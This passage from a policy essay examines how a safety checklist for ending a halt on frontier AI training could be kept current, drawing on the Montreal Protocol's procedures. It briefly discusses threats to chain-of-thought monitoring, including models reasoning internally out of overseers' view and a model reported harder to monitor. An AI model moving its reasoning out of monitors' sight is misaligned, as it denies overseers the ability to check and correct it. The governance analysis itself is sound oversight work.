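| Items added each year | Years until the list is clear | Items solved by then |
|---|---|---|
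| 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 12 | 36 |
| 3 | Never | No limit |

With two additions a year, researchers would have solved 18 items after six years and still have six left. A government in that position might reasonably decide that the list was a permanent ban and stop enforcing it. The completion date also depends heavily on the pace of research. If researchers solved 2.5 items a year instead of three, clearing the list would take 24 years instead of 12.

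Some additions to the checklist would justify delaying the restart, because they would cover dangers that nobody had noticed when the author wrote the first version. Others would delay it just as much but only split an old item in two, or reopen one that developers had already satisfied with an earlier model.

Deletions have the opposite effect. If the author added nothing and dropped one unsolved item a year, the list would be empty in three years, with nine problems solved and three abandoned. Anyone who tracked only the length of the list might attribute this to faster research. The author could prevent this mistake by publishing separate yearly totals for items solved, added, split, reopened and deleted.

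### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have kept one set of strict technical rules up to date for almost 40 years. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the treaty under which countries have phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members, called parties, can tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty:

1. Experts report. The parties must review the controls at least every four years and convene expert panels at least a year before each review, under the text in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6*. (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme.)
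2. The secretariat circulates any proposed change at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. Under the original rules in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals. Today it must include a majority of the developing countries that get special terms under the treaty and a majority of the other parties.
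4. The change, called an adjustment, binds every party, normally six months after official notice. No parliament has to ratify it.

Three expert panels assess the science of the ozone layer, environmental effects, and technology and economics. They have completed nine full assessments since 1991 and will finish a tenth at the end of 2026, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026). They also publish progress reports every year, and the technology panel answers specific questions from the parties, such as which uses of a chemical still deserve an exemption.

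Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol take effect fairly quickly, after about eight months in two cases. The parties agreed one set in London on 29 June 1990, and it came into force on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). Most of another set, adopted on 7 December 1995, came into force on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996).

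An adjustment changes the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. The parties have controlled new chemicals through amendments, which bind only the countries that ratify them. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Amendments* lists five, from 1990 to 2016.

A checklist could use the same two routes. Its author would use the quick route to replace the evidence required for an existing problem and the slow route to add a new problem. If somebody invented a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the monitoring item could require it within months.

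The treaty's limits are mostly percentages of what a country used or produced in a base year, so everyone can see whether a change makes them stricter. Changes to the checklist can be harder to judge. Replacing one monitorability test with another could make an item easier or harder to pass, and experts might not agree which.

Regular reports also depend on continued funding. In July 2026 the secretariat set out ways to make the treaty's operations more efficient, including having the panels publish progress reports every four years instead of every year. Panel meetings had made up only 4–6% of the treaty trust fund's annual costs since 2022.

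### Fixed dates and triggers

The parties to the Montreal Protocol wrote the four-year limit into the treaty, so nobody can postpone a review indefinitely by refusing to agree on a date. Whoever adopts the checklist could do the same by putting the review dates in the law or agreement that establishes the halt.

A date alone doesn't guarantee a new version, because members can meet on time and still agree on nothing. The Protocol's drafters addressed this in 1987 by making a future cut automatic. Consumption would have to fall to half its 1986 level in 1998 unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A checklist author's revised draft could likewise take effect on a set date unless the adopter voted to stop it. Stalling would then no longer preserve the old version, but the author would gain a good deal of power.

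Fixed review dates would not have helped with Astra, so the checklist also needs triggers, which are events specified in advance that reopen an item before its next review. Some could come from Korbak's talk, which named four threats to chain-of-thought monitoring: models' reasoning could drift away from readable English, developers could train on the reasoning directly, other training could distort it indirectly, and models could reason internally instead of in words. A drafter in 2025 could have turned the last threat into a trigger by reopening the item whenever a new model could reason internally through steps its predecessor had to write out.

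Developers would usually see such an event first and might prefer not to report it. Reporting duties like those in Anthropic's framework, which includes civil penalties for false statements, would make it riskier for developers to stay silent.

Triggers can also be too sensitive. If any serious security incident had reopened the whole list, this year's incidents would have kept it open for months. It would be better to reopen only the affected item and give the author a deadline, perhaps 60 days, to change it or explain why not. A new proof or method that makes an old requirement unnecessary should also trigger a revision, so that developers can stop working on that requirement without waiting for the next review.

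### Frozen versions

A developer halfway through a long research programme will want protection from these changes. The IPCC protects its writers by setting cut-off dates for the research they assess. Skea explained in Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver 'synthesis' report only by end of 2029* that later assessments can consider research that misses a cut-off.

The Montreal Protocol made an allowance for factories that were already under construction or under contract when it opened for signature in September 1987. Countries could add those factories' output to the 1986 figure that set their limits, if they finished building by the end of 1990 and national consumption stayed within 0.5 kilograms per person.

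A developer could register its work under the current version of the checklist, and the assessor would judge it by that version for a fixed period. Freezing the list can save a lot of time. Suppose researchers clear three items a year from the 12-item list while two new ones are added. If the additions stopped after two years, ten items would remain, and researchers would clear them in another three years and four months. The total would be about five years and four months, compared with 12 years if the additions continued.

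But freezing the checklist is more dangerous than closing a climate report to late papers, because an old version could let a company train a system that the checklist's author already knew to be unsafe. For example, a developer that registered in July 2025 could have insisted in September 2026 that the assessor rely on the written reasoning of the developer's model. Companies would also rush to register whenever they heard a stricter version was coming.

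The author could exempt a registered developer from items added for new problems after it registered, but still require it to accept a replacement for a test that had stopped working. The author would need to publish its evidence that the test had failed, or it could use this exception to get around the freeze at any time. A newly discovered danger might still be too serious to wait for the next version, so the adopter would also need the power to override the freeze in an emergency.

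### A higher bar for removing items

An adopter worried that the checklist will be quietly weakened could let a simple majority add an item but require two-thirds to remove one. The Montreal Protocol originally had a milder version of this rule. Adding new cuts and stopping the 1998 cut both required two-thirds of the votes, but the countries in favor had to represent at least half of consumption to add cuts and at least two-thirds to stop the 1998 cut.

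A rule like this makes the list more likely to grow than to shrink, which worsens the problem in the 12-item example. It also protects bad items as well as good ones. In September 2026, just over a third of the members could have kept a chain-of-thought test that the others no longer trusted.

The adopter could avoid some of this by requiring a two-thirds vote to remove a problem but only a simple majority to change the evidence for it. A majority could then weaken an item by replacing a hard test with an easy one. To guard against that, the author could run both tests on the same existing models and publish the results before the vote. If three of ten models passed the old test and nine passed the new one, the majority would need to explain the difference. The comparison alone would not show that the new test was too easy, since the old test might have failed models for bad reasons.

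### Early release

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky argued for publishing early and revising often. He noted that mature industries can measure their risks. Nuclear regulators estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core, and drug regulators ask for studies of a drug's effects. AI has no comparable record, and building one could take decades because the most worrying systems do not exist yet. Some people want to delay AI development until then, and others want to delay regulation, but Karnofsky found both ideas unattractive because of the potential wait.

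The alternative was to develop safety rules the way technology companies develop products, by publishing a rough policy, trying it and fixing what goes wrong. Google DeepMind took this approach in 2024 when it called its first safety framework exploratory and said it expected to change it. Karnofsky thought critics should worry less about a policy's lack of rigour and more about how often the company revises it, and whether it lists open questions and eventually answers them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* applies a similar idea to law, suggesting that policymakers could start with a lighter approach and adapt it as models and evaluators improve.

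Much of this applies to drafting a checklist. Critics can start finding faults in a rough draft immediately, and researchers can use a list of open questions to decide where to look. Waiting for a perfect text would also prolong the halt in training.

However, Karnofsky was writing about rules for companies that keep working while the rules improve. A checklist for ending a halt is different, because a lax first version could allow a company to train a dangerous system before anyone revised it. A first version that is too strict would delay training, but the author could shorten the delay by relaxing an item later. The first binding version should therefore err on the strict side. But many later revisions would then relax the list, and outsiders would find it hard to tell an honest correction from the result of lobbying.

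Frequent revision also depends on learning from use, but nobody would be training frontier models under the list during a halt. The author could still learn something by trying drafts on existing models. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, so if Astra passed a draft monitorability item more easily than its predecessor did, the author would need to re-examine that item. The author could publish such drafts every month without binding anyone, and the adopter could bring a new version into force once a year.

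### Which authors could keep up

Developers could revise the checklist fastest, as Jared Kaplan's quick reply to OpenAI suggests, and they would be the first to know that a test had stopped working. They could relax an item just as quickly, as they have sometimes done with their own policies.

A single safety institute could probably replace a leaked or outdated set of test questions within weeks, because it would not need another country's consent. The institutes' network is much slower. It may produce later documents faster than it did its first guidance, but a 60-day deadline after a trigger looks unrealistic for ten governments.

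How quickly an international panel can revise the list depends mostly on whether governments must approve its wording. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report do not need that approval, so a panel with similar rules could update the list yearly and respond to some triggers. A panel that followed the IPCC's procedures would need about 16 weeks for its two rounds of review alone.

A panel of people who disagree would struggle to revise the whole list every year. Participants in the 2023 forecasting study spent eight weeks on essentially one question. At that rate, a panel that worked through 12 items one at a time would need 96 weeks, or nearly two years. The panel could still revise a single disputed item after a trigger, particularly if its members had agreed beforehand on what evidence would change their minds.
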